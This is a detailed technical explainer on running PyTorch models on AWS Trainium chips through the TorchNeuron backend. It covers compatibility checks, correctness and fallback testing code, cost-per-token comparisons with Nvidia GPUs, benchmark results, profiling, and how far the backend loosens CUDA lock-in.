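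Each row also gives the peak device memory and the number of Trainium cores that share the model. A model that fits on one GPU may need several Trainium cores. For example, a model with 20 billion parameters takes 40 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so it fits on one Nvidia H100, which has 80 gigabytes. A logical core on Trainium2 has about 26 gigabytes, so the same model needs at least two. The model code can stay the same, but the developer has to start several processes and tell PyTorch how to divide the parameters. Transformers has an option for this, `tp_plan="auto"`, for models that come with a plan for splitting them.

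Many models on the Hub are fine-tuned copies of a popular model, with the same layers but different parameter values. If the original passes, a copy of the same size and number format should run too, because it uses the same operators on tensors of the same shapes. The table is less useful to a team that designed its own model, because Amazon and Hugging Face have the most reason to fix popular models first.

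The table doesn't show CPU fallbacks or compare the model with a GPU. It also doesn't separate inference from training, which also needs the backward pass operators. A passing result is therefore good evidence that the code runs, but a developer still has to check the other two conditions.

Hugging Face has kept working on the failures. In *Taking Trainium3 to the Track*, Corvoysier (2026) writes that AWS gave the company a month's access to a Trainium3 machine through their partnership. The team spent most of the month testing Hugging Face models and "getting more of them to work". With five days left, Corvoysier tried LTX-2.5, a Lightricks model that generates video and sound together, and produced a 10-second clip.

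This is encouraging because LTX-2.5 is quite different from the language models that chip companies usually support first. But the people doing the work knew the libraries and the chip unusually well, so a typical customer might need longer. Hugging Face is also an AWS partner, and the table is hosted in AWS Neuron's account on the Hub. The scripts are published, though, so a sceptical reader can rerun a test without having to trust either company.

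### Using Hugging Face's libraries directly

Hugging Face advises Trainium users to replace Optimum Neuron with five of its standard libraries, according to *AWS, Trainium을 CUDA처럼 PyTorch 장치로 쓰는 네이티브 백엔드 TorchNeuron 공개*, which summarizes the company's introductory post on TorchNeuron:

| Library | What developers use it for |
|---|---|
| Transformers | Running and training language models and many others |
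| Diffusers | Generating images, video and sound |
| Accelerate | Running one training script on different kinds and numbers of chips |
| PEFT | Fine-tuning a small set of parameters instead of the whole model |
| TRL | Training language models on human preferences or with reinforcement learning |

With TorchNeuron, a script for generating text imports the standard `AutoModelForCausalLM` class, as it would on a GPU. Optimum Neuron had its own model classes, so the script imported `NeuronModelForCausalLM` instead. If Optimum Neuron had no class for a new model, the developer had to wait for one or write it. With TorchNeuron, a new model can work on Trainium as soon as it appears in Transformers, if Trainium supports its operators.

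Customers with the first Trainium or Inferentia2 can't use TorchNeuron, so they still need Optimum Neuron.

A short script for generating text on Trainium now looks like this:

```python
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name, padding_side="left")
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(name, dtype="auto").to("neuron")

inputs = tokenizer(prompt, return_tensors="pt",
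                   padding="max_length", max_length=128).to("neuron")
answer = model.generate(**inputs, max_new_tokens=200,
                        cache_implementation="static")
```

Most developers would leave out the padding and the static cache on a GPU. The script would also run on Trainium without them, but waiting for new shapes to compile could make it so slow that the developer adds them anyway. Hugging Face's examples for Trainium use both, along with a fixed image resolution. These options are ordinary parts of Transformers, though, and the edited script still works on a GPU.

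AWS says that Transformers, Diffusers, PEFT and Accelerate run on TorchNeuron "with no Neuron-specific path", but it doesn't mention TRL. That may be an oversight, since Hugging Face includes it. Even so, TRL needs testing the most of the five libraries, because some of its methods generate text during training. Those methods need the backward operators and must also handle text that keeps getting longer.

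The libraries also have optional features that depend on other packages, so a script may not run on Trainium even if the library it uses does. A Transformers script that sets `attn_implementation="flash_attention_2"` requires a GPU attention package. On Trainium, it should use `"sdpa"`, PyTorch's standard attention function. PEFT users often save memory by storing the main model in 4 bits with bitsandbytes, whose 4-bit kernels were first written for Nvidia GPUs.

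### What Amazon's operator tests cover

A model can use operators that no model in Hugging Face's table uses. The ATen test results that AWS publishes with each release give some indication of how well each operator works by itself. For each operator, PyTorch's developers keep a set of sample inputs with various shapes, number formats and options, including edge cases such as empty tensors. A test runs the operator on the device and compares the result with a trusted one, usually from the CPU.

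These tests are good evidence of correctness, partly because people outside Amazon wrote most of them. They are weaker evidence that an operator runs on Trainium rather than falling back to the CPU. The expected answers also come from the CPU, so an operator that falls back could easily pass. It helps to read the test results alongside AWS's operator compatibility table, which lists the operators Trainium supports and in which number formats.

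PyTorch's gradient tests usually use `gradcheck` in `float64`, which Trainium runs as `float32`. A successful test of the backward pass probably means that the gradient matched the CPU's within a wider margin.

The overall pass rate is also hard to apply to a particular model. Suppose that 95% of operators pass and a model uses 60 of them. If the failures were spread at random, the chance that all 60 work would be

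0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%.

The real chance is far higher, because Amazon will have started with the operators that most models use, such as matrix multiplication. The 5% that fail would mostly be rare ones, but a model that uses even one rare operator could still be affected.

A developer can avoid the guesswork by listing the operators that the model actually uses. This works on an ordinary computer:

```python
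from torch.utils._python_dispatch import TorchDispatchMode

class OperatorList(TorchDispatchMode):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.names = set()

    def __torch_dispatch__(self, func, types, args=(), kwargs=None):
        self.names.add(str(func))
        return func(*args, **(kwargs or {}))

used = OperatorList()
with used:
    loss = loss_fn(model(x), y)
    loss.backward()
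print(sorted(used.names))
```

The output contains names such as `aten.mm.default`, which the developer can look up in AWS's table before renting a Trainium server. The output includes the backward operators because the script calls `loss.backward()` inside the `with` block. A few names will differ on Trainium because PyTorch has a special version of attention for CPUs.

A model can fail even if every operator in it passes its own test. In October, AWS fixed a compiler bug that wrongly removed copies within a key-value cache. Testing one operator at a time would make this bug hard to find, because the compiler can only remove a copy when it compiles several operators together. Fusing operators also changes rounding. A team that plans to compile a model therefore needs to test the compiled version.

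### Testing with AI agents and 80,000 cores

Amazon also tests whole models. Hundt describes a thorough evaluation process "driven by agentic AI", meaning AI models that carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing, running and debugging a program. Chen and Patel say agentic coding is helping the Neuron team progress rapidly.

Agents suit this work because there are many models to try. An agent could take a model that nobody at Amazon has used, run it on a CPU and on Trainium, find the first layer where the results differ, and write a small test that reproduces the problem. The main risk is that an agent that writes both an operator and its test can make the same mistake in both, so that incorrect code passes. This is another reason to value PyTorch's existing tests.

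Amazon gives customers some similar tools. In August, AWS added a skill, a set of instructions for a coding agent, that covers the whole process of porting a Hugging Face model to the vLLM Neuron plugin. Another skill checks that the ported model is equivalent to the original. The plugin has its own code for each model, so someone who wants to serve an unsupported model through vLLM may need these tools even if the model already runs in Transformers.

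Chen and Patel report that Amazon uses up to 80,000 physical cores for automated quality control tests. If these are NeuronCores, with eight per chip, that is 10,000 chips, or 625 ordinary Trainium2 servers. By contrast, they say they had to "fight tooth and nail" to get engineers at other AI chip makers a reasonably stable set of machines for testing.

TorchNeuron changes often, and any change to the compiler can break a model that worked the day before. Engineers can catch this before the release only by rerunning the model on a real chip. With 80,000 cores, they could run a ten-minute test that needs 64 cores 1,250 times at once, or 7,500 times an hour, which is enough to try a large collection of popular models several times a day. This helps much less with a company's private model, which Amazon's engineers can't test unless the company shares it.

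### SemiAnalysis's trial on Trainium3

SemiAnalysis has published one of the few accounts of TorchNeuron from outside Amazon and Hugging Face. Its engineers ran TorchNeuron with TorchTitan in a trial of Trainium3. Chen and Patel "love the overall direction" but judge the software "nowhere close to the maturity of the CUDA ecosystem".

Both parts of this verdict are believable. The engineers hit a couple of bugs in two weeks, which isn't many for a new backend, and evidently could keep working. But CUDA has had far more users for far longer, and they may have already found problems that newcomers no longer hit. On Trainium, a developer with an unusual model is more likely to be the first to try it.

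TorchTitan is also a fairly easy test of compatibility. AWS recommends it to customers, so Amazon's engineers have probably tested it heavily. An old research project with a custom training loop, data loader and layers would be a harder test. SemiAnalysis's experience is most relevant to teams willing to use TorchTitan.

Neuron Explorer, Amazon's profiler, impressed Chen and Patel more than any other part of the software. They call it "way better" than the profilers from Nvidia and AMD. A good profiler helps developers find the cause faster when code runs badly, though it doesn't make more code run. AWS says the October version can match memory use to the line of Python that caused it. This helps when a model that fitted on a large GPU runs out of memory on a smaller NeuronCore.

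Developers outside these companies can report bugs on GitHub, where Amazon now develops TorchNeuron in public. Before starting a port, it is worth searching the `torch-neuronx` repository for the model's name and any rare operators it uses.

### Checking a particular model

For correctness, the simplest test is to run the same input on the CPU and on Trainium and compare the outputs:

```python
import copy
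import torch

model.eval()                                   # turns off random dropout
on_chip = copy.deepcopy(model).to("neuron")

with torch.no_grad():
    expected = model(x)
    actual = on_chip(x.to("neuron")).cpu()

torch.testing.assert_close(actual, expected, rtol=0.02, atol=0.02)
```

The call to `eval()` turns off dropout, a technique many models use during training that randomly sets some values to zero. Two kinds of chip usually produce different random numbers from the same seed, so with dropout on, the outputs would differ even if every operator were correct. The margin of 0.02 is a reasonable start for `bfloat16`, in which neighboring values are up to 0.8% apart. Rounding errors can build up in a deep model, so a slightly larger difference isn't proof of a bug, but a sudden jump at one layer is more suspicious.

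Comparing the text a language model generates on two devices word for word is a poor test of the model. For example, if two possible next words score 14.2 and 14.1, `bfloat16` rounds the scores to 14.1875 and 14.125, which are neighboring values because the format's spacing in this range is 0.0625. One rounding difference earlier in the model could bring the second word level with the first or put it ahead. If the devices then choose different words, they continue from different texts and could end up with completely different but reasonable answers.

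A better test is to give both devices the same fixed text and compare their scores for the next word at each position. In August, AWS added a tool that does this for models that run through vLLM. It can also capture intermediate tensors and examine the key-value cache.

A training script needs a longer comparison, because a slightly wrong gradient may not show up in the first few steps. A developer can start from the same saved parameters on both chips, feed in the same batches in the same order, and plot the two losses. The losses should stay close at first, then drift apart a little as rounding differences accumulate. If the loss on Trainium settles at a clearly higher level, something is wrong. Amazon ran this kind of comparison in its launch demonstration.

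There are a few ways to find out whether any of the work ran on the CPU:

- **Read the fallback warnings.** Some scripts turn off all warnings to keep their output tidy, so the developer should search for `filterwarnings("ignore")` first. Python normally shows a repeated warning only once, so a single line can stand for a fallback in every layer.
- **Compile the model with `fullgraph=True`.** If the model compiles and runs with this setting, nothing inside it has fallen back. The test is strict, and some models that work well in eager mode will fail it.
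- **Look at the data transfers.** Since October, Neuron Explorer has shown each copy between host and chip and the PyTorch operation that caused it. Copies in the middle of a layer are a strong sign of fallback. This feature requires version 2.31 or later of Amazon's driver.

These checks might take a day for a small model. A team that plans to spend months training on Trainium should do them before it starts, because a fallback that adds one second per step would add more than eleven days over a million steps.

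### Code most and least likely to run unchanged

AWS says that language, vision, video, multimodal and state-space models all run on TorchNeuron, so the type of model is a weak guide. The way its developers wrote the code matters more. These are reasonable expectations, from the easiest case to the hardest:

| Kind of code | What to expect |
|---|---|
| A popular Transformers model that passes in Hugging Face's table | Runs; fixed shapes make it much more practical |
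| Training code with standard PyTorch layers and `torch.accelerator` | Runs in eager mode; `torch.compile` needs the Neuron backend |
| TorchTitan with a model family that AWS supports | Runs, with some risk of bugs |
| A script with `cuda` written throughout | Needs many small edits |
| A model whose tensor sizes or branches depend on the data | Runs in eager mode, but compiles often and may not form one graph |
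| Signal processing or scientific code with complex numbers or `float64` | May run, but needs careful checks of the results |
| A model that depends on CUDA or Triton kernels | Doesn't run until someone replaces the kernels |

A model that runs in Transformers may also lack ready-made software for serving it at scale. Amazon's preview plugin for SGLang, for example, serves image and video models on Trainium2 but large language models only on Trainium3. A team that rents Trainium2 can't use the plugin to serve Kimi-K3, a large language model, even if all the model's operators work on the chip.

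Newer code is also more likely to run unchanged. Code from the past year or two is more likely to choose its device in one place and use PyTorch's own attention function. A research project from 2021 may have `cuda` in dozens of files and depend on an unmaintained package. Such a project can be difficult to run even on a current Nvidia GPU, so it helps to get it working there first, with a recent version of PyTorch, to separate problems caused by the code's age from those caused by Trainium.

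## Speed and cost compared with Nvidia GPUs

A model can run on Trainium without any changes and still cost more than it did on a GPU. To tell whether switching saves money, a customer needs to know how much work the chip does in an hour and what that hour costs.

### Throughput, latency and utilization

Throughput is how much work a system finishes in a given time, such as tokens per second. Latency is how long one request takes. AWS's *Trn1/Trn1n Inference Performance* reports both for ALBERT, a small language model, on the first Trainium: 3,443 inferences a second, with a median latency of 9.29 milliseconds. Multiplying throughput by latency shows that the server was working on about 32 requests at once. If it had taken them one at a time with the same latency, it would have finished about 108 a second.

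Larger batches usually raise throughput but make each user wait longer. The longer wait is fine for an overnight job but bad for a voice assistant, so which chip is better may depend on the workload.

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that a program actually uses. Training a conventional language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. If a Trainium2 chip trains a model with 8 billion parameters at 6,000 tokens a second, it performs

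6 × 8 billion × 6,000 = 288 trillion operations a second,

which is 43% of the 667 trillion that AWS gives as its 16-bit peak.

Low utilization often means a chip is running slower than it could, but not when memory is the limit. In the earlier example, memory limits the Trainium3 chip to 70 tokens a second, which uses only about 0.4% of its peak 8-bit speed. In such cases, engineers look at the share of memory bandwidth in use instead.

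This also makes peak figures a poor way to compare chips. Tom's Hardware points out that a Trainium3 UltraServer matches Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, at 360 petaflops of 8-bit arithmetic. The UltraServer has 144 chips, so each has half the peak of one Nvidia GPU. In a November benchmark of coding agents, however, the two chips processed about the same number of tokens.

### Deepgram's speech model on Trainium2

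The most detailed published result for TorchNeuron comes from Deepgram, which sells speech recognition and other voice software. Deepgram and AWS engineers moved its transcription model, Nova-3, to Trainium2, starting from ordinary PyTorch code. Le Fil IA's *Comment Deepgram a optimisé son IA vocale à grande échelle* (2026), an AI-written French summary of AWS's case study, describes the work:

1. The engineers ran Nova-3 in eager mode to find operators that fell back to the CPU.
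2. They compiled its two halves, the encoder and the decoder, as separate graphs with fixed shapes. They found no fallbacks in the compiled version.
3. They compared each layer's output with the CPU's, and checked that the share of words the model got wrong stayed at its usual level.
4. They replaced several layers with fused kernels from Amazon's NKI Library, and profiled the model to decide what to change next.
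5. They tried batch sizes from 1 to 128 and kept the one with the highest throughput.

The final version runs eight copies of the model on one trn2.3xlarge, a small Trainium2 server. Deepgram's own server software calls the chip through a runtime written in Rust.

According to EconoTimes' *Amazon Plans TorchNeuron Beta to Bring PyTorch to Trainium Chips* (2026), this setup handled 11% to 70% more audio per dollar than Deepgram's previous compute options, making the same audio 10% to 41% cheaper to process. The work took several months.

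This is good evidence that TorchNeuron can save a company money, but the range is very wide. Le Fil IA notes that the gain is relative to Deepgram's own baseline, with no figure for seconds of audio processed, so an outsider can't compare it with a current Nvidia GPU. Some of the gain may also come from the months of tuning, if the earlier version was tuned less. The result covers only offline batches, such as call-centre recordings, and not Deepgram's live voice agents, which have to answer quickly.

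### Other results from Amazon, its customers and Yotta Labs

Decart, which makes live video effects, says it cut processing time on Trainium from 40 milliseconds to 10 in an early test, according to GeekRadar's *Why Amazon wants Decart’s software for Trainium, in milliseconds* (2026). A camera recording 30 frames a second produces a new frame every 33 milliseconds, so the effect falls behind the camera at 40 milliseconds but keeps up at 10, with time left for other work. Amazon agreed on 23 November to buy Decart's software. The test shows how much good software can speed up processing on Trainium, but it doesn't show that a GPU would be slower.

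Splash Music, whose model turns humming into songs, said at AWS's December 2025 conference that moving from GPUs to Trainium had cut its costs by 54%. TorchNeuron was still in private beta at the time.

Amazon's general claims also predate TorchNeuron's public release. The investor newsletter UncoverAlpha reports AWS's claim that Trainium2 offers 30–40% better price-performance than servers with Nvidia's A100 or H100, which would make the same work 23–29% cheaper. Introl's *Amazon's Trainium3 throws down the gauntlet in the AI chip wars* repeats Amazon's bolder claim that customers halve their training and inference costs. These are marketing claims, and the H100 dates from 2022, so they are of little use for choosing between today's chips.

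Yotta Labs (2026), which develops software for several kinds of AI chip, used newer hardware. It tested six models that generate images or video on Trainium2, Trainium3 and two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the more recent B300. Trainium produced more per dollar on all six. But the company ran its own compiled software, Difflet, on Trainium and Hugging Face's standard Diffusers library on the GPUs. Yotta Labs argues that a team would deploy Diffusers on GPUs today, which is reasonable, but the test therefore compares tuned with untuned software as well as different chips. If compiling the GPU version made it 1.5 times as fast, any Trainium lead of less than 1.5 times would disappear.

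### Trainium3 against Nvidia's GB300

The strongest result for Trainium comes from a benchmark that Amazon doesn't control. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduced an open-source test from SemiAnalysis that replays the work of AI coding agents. Its first data set came from 393 sessions that Claude Code users had shared (Faisal, 2026, *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark*). The median request has about 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens.

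Amazon submitted its first Trainium3 results on 25 November. The model was GLM-5.2/5.3, which has 744 billion parameters, running in a 4-bit format on vLLM. The benchmark measures tokens per dollar at several speeds, where the speed is what all but the slowest 10% of users receive. For the cost, SemiAnalysis estimates what a large cloud company pays to own and run each chip: $1.05 an hour for Trainium3 and $2.31 for the GB300. Dividing out these costs gives the relative output of a single chip:

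| Tokens per second for each user | Trainium3's output per dollar (GB300 = 1) | Implied output per chip (GB300 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| About 140 | 1.98 | 0.90 |
| About 190 | 2.18 | 0.99 |
| About 250 | 2.28 | 1.04 |
| About 350 | 2.01 | 0.91 |

EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reports a 4% lead, which matches Trainium3's best point in the table. At the other three points, the GB300 does slightly more work per chip. Nearly all of Trainium3's advantage therefore comes from its lower cost, and customers benefit only if AWS passes the savings on.

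Even so, matching the GB300 chip for chip is a considerable achievement. In *AWS Challenger*, Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) attribute part of it to hardware that moves data efficiently. In their tests, Trainium reached its peak memory bandwidth with small transfers, which they say Nvidia's GPUs can't do. AWS engineers helped validate those tests.

The GB300 returned its first token sooner, and Chen and colleagues also see room for improvement there. Agents make many short calls, so this delay adds up. An extra second at the start of each call would add 100 seconds to a task with 100 calls in a row, however quickly the later tokens arrived.

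The GB300 is no longer Nvidia's best system. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its newer Vera Rubin NVL72 led the agent tests in another benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints. According to Faisal, Nvidia's own figures on SemiAnalysis's dashboard show Vera Rubin producing 3.3 times as many tokens per dollar as Trainium3. SemiAnalysis's *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar* estimates that a Vera Rubin chip costs $3.61 an hour to own, so it would produce about 11 times as many tokens per chip as Trainium3. That is a surprisingly large jump from the GB300, and it may hold only at speeds that suit Vera Rubin. But Chen and colleagues also put Vera Rubin ahead of Trainium3, so Amazon's lead is over Nvidia's previous generation.

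SemiAnalysis calls Amazon's results an "official preview" that may change. A week later, Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) still concluded in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* that Trainium3 outperforms the GB300 per dollar.

It isn't clear how much of this result a TorchNeuron user could reproduce. Amazon's vLLM plugin has used TorchNeuron's compilation route by default since October, so the benchmark may well have used TorchNeuron. But AWS's vLLM instructions don't list GLM as a supported model and include 4-bit weights only for GPT-OSS, so Amazon probably used code that most customers didn't have yet. EconoTimes reports that TorchNeuron's FP8 support was still in private beta at launch, although AWS's documentation lists the format for Trainium3. A team that stays with 16-bit numbers is unlikely to come close to the benchmark's speed.

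None of these results compares TorchNeuron with the same PyTorch code on a current Nvidia GPU. Amazon ran one script on two chips in its launch demonstration but did not report running times. Nearly all the measured results are for inference. Chen and Patel say Trainium is "now good for Training too", but a team planning a long training run would still need to time its own steps on both chips.

### When a move pays for itself

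Once a team has measured the speed on both chips, the comparison takes one formula:

cost per million tokens = hourly price ÷ tokens per hour × 1,000,000

Suppose a GPU costs $10 an hour and produces 20 million tokens an hour, which is $0.50 per million tokens. A Trainium chip that is 40% cheaper and runs at 70% of the speed would cost $6 an hour and produce 14 million tokens, or about $0.43 per million. The saving per token is about 14%, much less than the 40% saving per hour.

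On a GPU bill of $100,000 a month, that is about $14,300. If moving the code costs $60,000, the team recovers the money in 4.2 months. The result depends heavily on speed:

| Trainium's speed compared with the GPU | Change in cost at a 40% lower hourly price | Time to recover $60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% higher | Never |
| 60% | None | Never |
| 70% | 14% lower | 4.2 months |
| 80% | 25% lower | 2.4 months |
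| 100% | 40% lower | 1.5 months |

Moving to Trainium is pointless at 60% of the GPU's speed but worthwhile at 70%. An untuned first run can therefore be misleading. A few weeks of work on the slowest kernels might make the move worthwhile, but the team won't know in advance whether it will.

The size of the bill matters just as much. At $10,000 a month and the same 14% saving, recovering $60,000 would take about three and a half years, and Amazon would probably have released several new chips by then.

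Deepgram's results show how uncertain the calculation can be. Suppose a company with a $100,000 monthly bill spends $200,000 on several months of tuning. At the top of Deepgram's range it would recover the money in about five months, and at the bottom in about 20. (These costs are invented, as Deepgram's are not public.)

The savings start only when the service moves to Trainium, so the payback period begins after the months of porting. The company may also have to maintain two versions of its software and test each new Neuron release. If this work cost $5,000 a month in engineering time, the payback period in the first example would rise from 4.2 months to 6.5.

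### What an hour of chip time costs

AWS rents chips by the server, and the price depends on the region and on how long the customer commits. The right number for the formula is the customer's own quote for each server, divided by the number of chips if the speed is per chip. SemiAnalysis's estimates of the cost of ownership are more useful for comparing the chips themselves:

| Chip | Estimated cost per chip-hour to a large cloud company |
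|---|---|
| Trainium3 | $1.05 |
| AMD MI355X | $1.50 |
| Nvidia GB200 | $1.86 |
| Nvidia B300 | $2.26 |
| Nvidia GB300 | $2.31 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | $3.61 |

AWS customers pay more than these rates because AWS adds its own margin. Xie and colleagues write that rival chip sellers charge "huge markups", so Amazon can undercut them and still make a good profit. If AWS charged 2.5 times its cost for Trainium3 and 1.5 times its cost for the GB300, the hourly prices would be $2.63 and $3.47. Customers would then pay only 24% less for Trainium3, although it costs Amazon 55% less to own.

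Dividing these costs by throughput gives a cost per token, but two such figures are comparable only if they count the same tokens. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B · Performance per Dollar* gives a surprisingly low $0.10 per million tokens for the GB300 at 246 tokens a second per user. At $2.31 an hour, each chip gets through about 23 million tokens an hour. Most of these are probably input tokens, which the chips can often reuse from a cache. The benchmark's median request has about 320 input tokens for each output token, so the cost would be closer to $32 per million counting only output tokens.

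The same page shows that, at 195 tokens a second, the older GB200 has an 18% advantage over the newer GB300 in cost per token. At about that speed, Trainium3's lead would be roughly 1.8 times against the GB200, compared with 2.18 times against the GB300.

### Finding lost speed with a profiler

If a model runs at half the expected speed, the cause could be Python, the compiler, the memory or the network. A profiler records what each part of the system does and when. PyTorch's own profiler, `torch.profiler`, works on Trainium with the same code as on a GPU:

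```python
from torch.profiler import profile

for _ in range(5):
    train_step()                        # compiles first
torch.accelerator.synchronize()

with profile(record_shapes=True) as prof:
    for _ in range(3):
        train_step()
    torch.accelerator.synchronize()

prof.export_chrome_trace("trace.json")
```

The resulting file contains a timeline of operators. This is often enough to find the slow part of the model, but an operator that takes 2 milliseconds might be slow for several reasons. Neuron Explorer adds what happens on the chip. Simpson describes how it traces a program from PyTorch down to the hardware and links each event to the line of source code responsible. An engineer can look for patterns such as these:

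| What the timeline shows | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| A long pause when the input size changes | Compilation | Padding to fixed shapes |
| Copies to the host in the middle of a layer | CPU fallback | Replacing the operator |
| Short bursts of work with gaps between them | Python can't issue operators fast enough | `torch.compile` |
| Data transfers busy, tensor engine mostly idle | Memory bandwidth | Fusion, or a larger batch |
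| Cores waiting for one another | Communication or uneven work | Dividing the model differently |

The timeline also shows how much time a fix could save. Yotta Labs' *NeuronMM* (2025) reports a matrix-multiplication kernel that averages 1.35 times the speed of AWS's own. If a training step takes one second and spends 0.45 seconds on matrix multiplication, a kernel like that would save about 0.12 seconds. If the same step loses 0.3 seconds to CPU fallbacks, it makes more sense to fix those first, and doing so probably takes less skill.

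For a company with very large computing bills, even the last few percent of performance can be worth the effort. At AWS's December 2025 conference, Jonathan Gray of Anthropic described how its engineers had optimized their kernels to reach 60% utilization of the tensor engine on Trainium2 and over 90% on Trainium3. Anthropic has specialists who write kernels for Trainium, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to what a new TorchNeuron user will get.

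Chen and Patel rate Neuron Explorer above Nvidia's and AMD's profilers and describe what it can do as "GPU Impossible". They emphasize its fine detail, which they show in several demonstrations. One, made as a joke, draws a picture of Nafea Bshara, an AWS vice president, in the profiler's display. To draw a picture like this, the programmer must be able to control when small pieces of work run, and the timeline must be detailed enough to show them.

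The chip's design probably explains much of the difference. Software sets the order of each Trainium engine's work beforehand, so a timeline can show what each engine was doing and what it was waiting for. On a GPU, the hardware switches between thousands of threads. A profiler can count how often they waited, but it is harder to show one clear sequence of events.

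## How CUDA holds developers, and how much of that hold TorchNeuron loosens

A company may stay on Nvidia GPUs even if it finds Trainium cheaper, because moving takes work, the new system may break in unfamiliar ways, and the code may run slowly until someone tunes it. Together these obstacles make up lock-in. So much software and experience has built up around CUDA since Nvidia released it in 2007 that "leaving CUDA" can mean several different jobs. TorchNeuron makes some of these jobs easy but barely affects others.

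### CUDA layer by layer

| Layer | What Nvidia users rely on | Effect of TorchNeuron on the cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Framework support | PyTorch's `cuda` backend | Removes most of it |
| Tuned libraries | cuBLAS, cuDNN, NCCL | Lowers it |
| Debugging tools | Nvidia's Nsight profilers and CUDA debugger | Lowers it |
| Trained engineers | People who know PyTorch, CUDA or both | Lowers it for model developers only |
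| Language and compiler | CUDA C++ | Leaves it |
| Third-party kernels | Packages written for Nvidia GPUs | Leaves it |
| Availability | Every large cloud, and ordinary desktop PCs | Leaves it |

TorchNeuron does the most for framework support. A training loop keeps its normal form, and most of the edits still needed are to device names, but coverage of PyTorch is incomplete. Frontier's *AWS TorchNeuron Opens PyTorch to Trainium* (2026), an analysis for technology executives, cites AWS's release notes on an August run of PyTorch's tests. Of about 154,000 results, 69,000 were skipped tests. PyTorch's normal rules account for 30,000 of these, but Amazon had deliberately excluded the other 39,000, or 31% of the tests that should have applied. About 22,000 of the exclusions involved operators with no native Trainium version. A rare operator can have as many tests as a common one, so the share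 of models that run into trouble should be far below 31%. The beta also excludes or restricts sparse tensors, which store only the nonzero entries, and some forms of attention and quantization (storing numbers in fewer bits).

New PyTorch features may also reach Trainium late, as `torch.compile` did.

PyTorch users can leave Nvidia's tuned libraries with almost no work. Amazon's compiler and kernels replace cuBLAS and cuDNN, and Neuron Collectives replaces NCCL. A typical script's only direct reference to these libraries is the word `"nccl"`. Users may lose speed, because Nvidia's engineers have tuned the libraries for years. TorchNeuron doesn't help with C++ programs that call cuBLAS directly, without PyTorch.

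Amazon may already be ahead of Nvidia in profiling tools, since Chen and Patel preferred Neuron Explorer to Nvidia's profilers. Engineers can also keep using `torch.profiler`. But they lose nearly two decades of other people's questions and answers about CUDA errors, and Amazon can't easily supply an equivalent for Neuron. Someone who searches for an obscure Neuron compiler error may find only AWS's help page.

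A researcher who writes PyTorch can be useful on Trainium within days, though they have to learn to keep tensor shapes fixed. A CUDA kernel engineer has to learn a chip with no threads and no automatic caches, and their company may have no one who can teach them.

TorchNeuron does little to loosen the hold of the CUDA language and third-party kernels, because Trainium can't run code written for Nvidia's chips. A company can plan the work of rewriting its own kernels, which AI agents should make cheaper, but it has less control over other people's kernels. When a research group publishes a new kind of attention with a GPU kernel, Nvidia users can try it the same day, while Trainium users have to write their own version or wait for someone else to do it.

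CUDA hardware is easier for developers to get than Trainium. A student with a gaming PC can write a CUDA kernel at home, time it, and later run it on a rented GPU from any large cloud company. There is no desktop Trainium card. Amazon's simulator lets the student check a kernel's results on a CPU but not measure its speed. Amazon plans to sell Trainium chips from late 2027, which will help companies with data centers but probably not students.

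### The case that a good backend is enough

Amazon's argument starts from the fact that developers work mostly in PyTorch. In its announcement, which Woollacott quotes, Amazon says that new chips used to mean "rewriting and revalidating work that took months to perfect". If these developers never write CUDA, they depend directly on PyTorch having a good backend for their chip, not on CUDA, and Amazon can supply such a backend for Trainium.

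Jana van Greunen, who directs PyTorch engineering at Meta, makes a similar case with Basile and Ko, who lead Google's work on its own PyTorch backend. In *Running PyTorch natively on Google TPUs* (2026), they argue that researchers should be able to write a model once and run it on the best hardware for the job. They add that companies now commonly own a mixture of chips, which makes portable code a necessity at large scale. AWS (2026) extends the argument to serving, where it wants hardware makers to add their chips through plugins instead of maintaining separate copies of the software.

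ServerNews' *Без CUDA никуда?* (2026), a Russian report on an article by the investment site The Motley Fool, also argues that Nvidia's software advantage is shrinking. It says PyTorch is still tuned for CUDA, so code that is easy to port may not run as fast on rival chips, but it predicts that those chips will improve now that more code can run on them.

Amazon's 85% figure for PyTorch is a share of developers, but a few companies with very large computing bills buy much of the hardware. Those companies employ kernel engineers and can afford to write kernels for a second chip, as Anthropic has done for Trainium. CUDA's hold is therefore probably strongest on companies that have built up custom GPU code but have no team to rewrite it.

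### The case that the hardest part remains

Frontier argues that a model written in standard PyTorch was never tied to CUDA. The expensive part is what a company has built around the model: custom kernels, serving software, assumptions about communication and number formats, tests, and knowledge of how its particular GPUs behave. TorchNeuron replaces little of this. Amazon's phrase "rewriting and revalidating" supports the point, because a team that no longer has to rewrite its code still has to check it.

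Two of Amazon's launch customers had to do some of this lower-level work. Cartesia ran its voice model after limited changes to its PyTorch code, but Frontier notes that the company was still writing NKI kernels for the layers that most affect speed. Deepgram's port took months, with help from AWS.

SemiAnalysis argues that the millions of outside developers who contribute to CUDA's ecosystem protect Nvidia more than Nvidia's own engineers do. It thinks AWS understands this and is open-sourcing its software to attract contributors of its own. The strategy is sensible, but contributors need chips to work on, and Trainium is much harder to get than a GPU.

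Habit also helps keep developers on CUDA. PyTorch developers are used to treating a GPU as one device with one large memory, whereas a Trainium chip usually appears as four or eight smaller devices. SemiAnalysis reports that expert kernel engineers like this arrangement, but that most researchers would want all eight cores to act as one device before they adopted Trainium widely. At the time of the report, AWS didn't plan to support that until mid-2026.

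Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a broader version of this argument in May, when he spent most of an earnings call arguing that the chip is no longer Nvidia's most important asset (Phillips, 2026, *Forget the Chip Itself*). The call was five months before TorchNeuron's public release, so it wasn't a reply to Amazon. Ahmed (2026), in *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps*, interprets a more recent statement by Huang as partly an effort to keep CUDA relevant.

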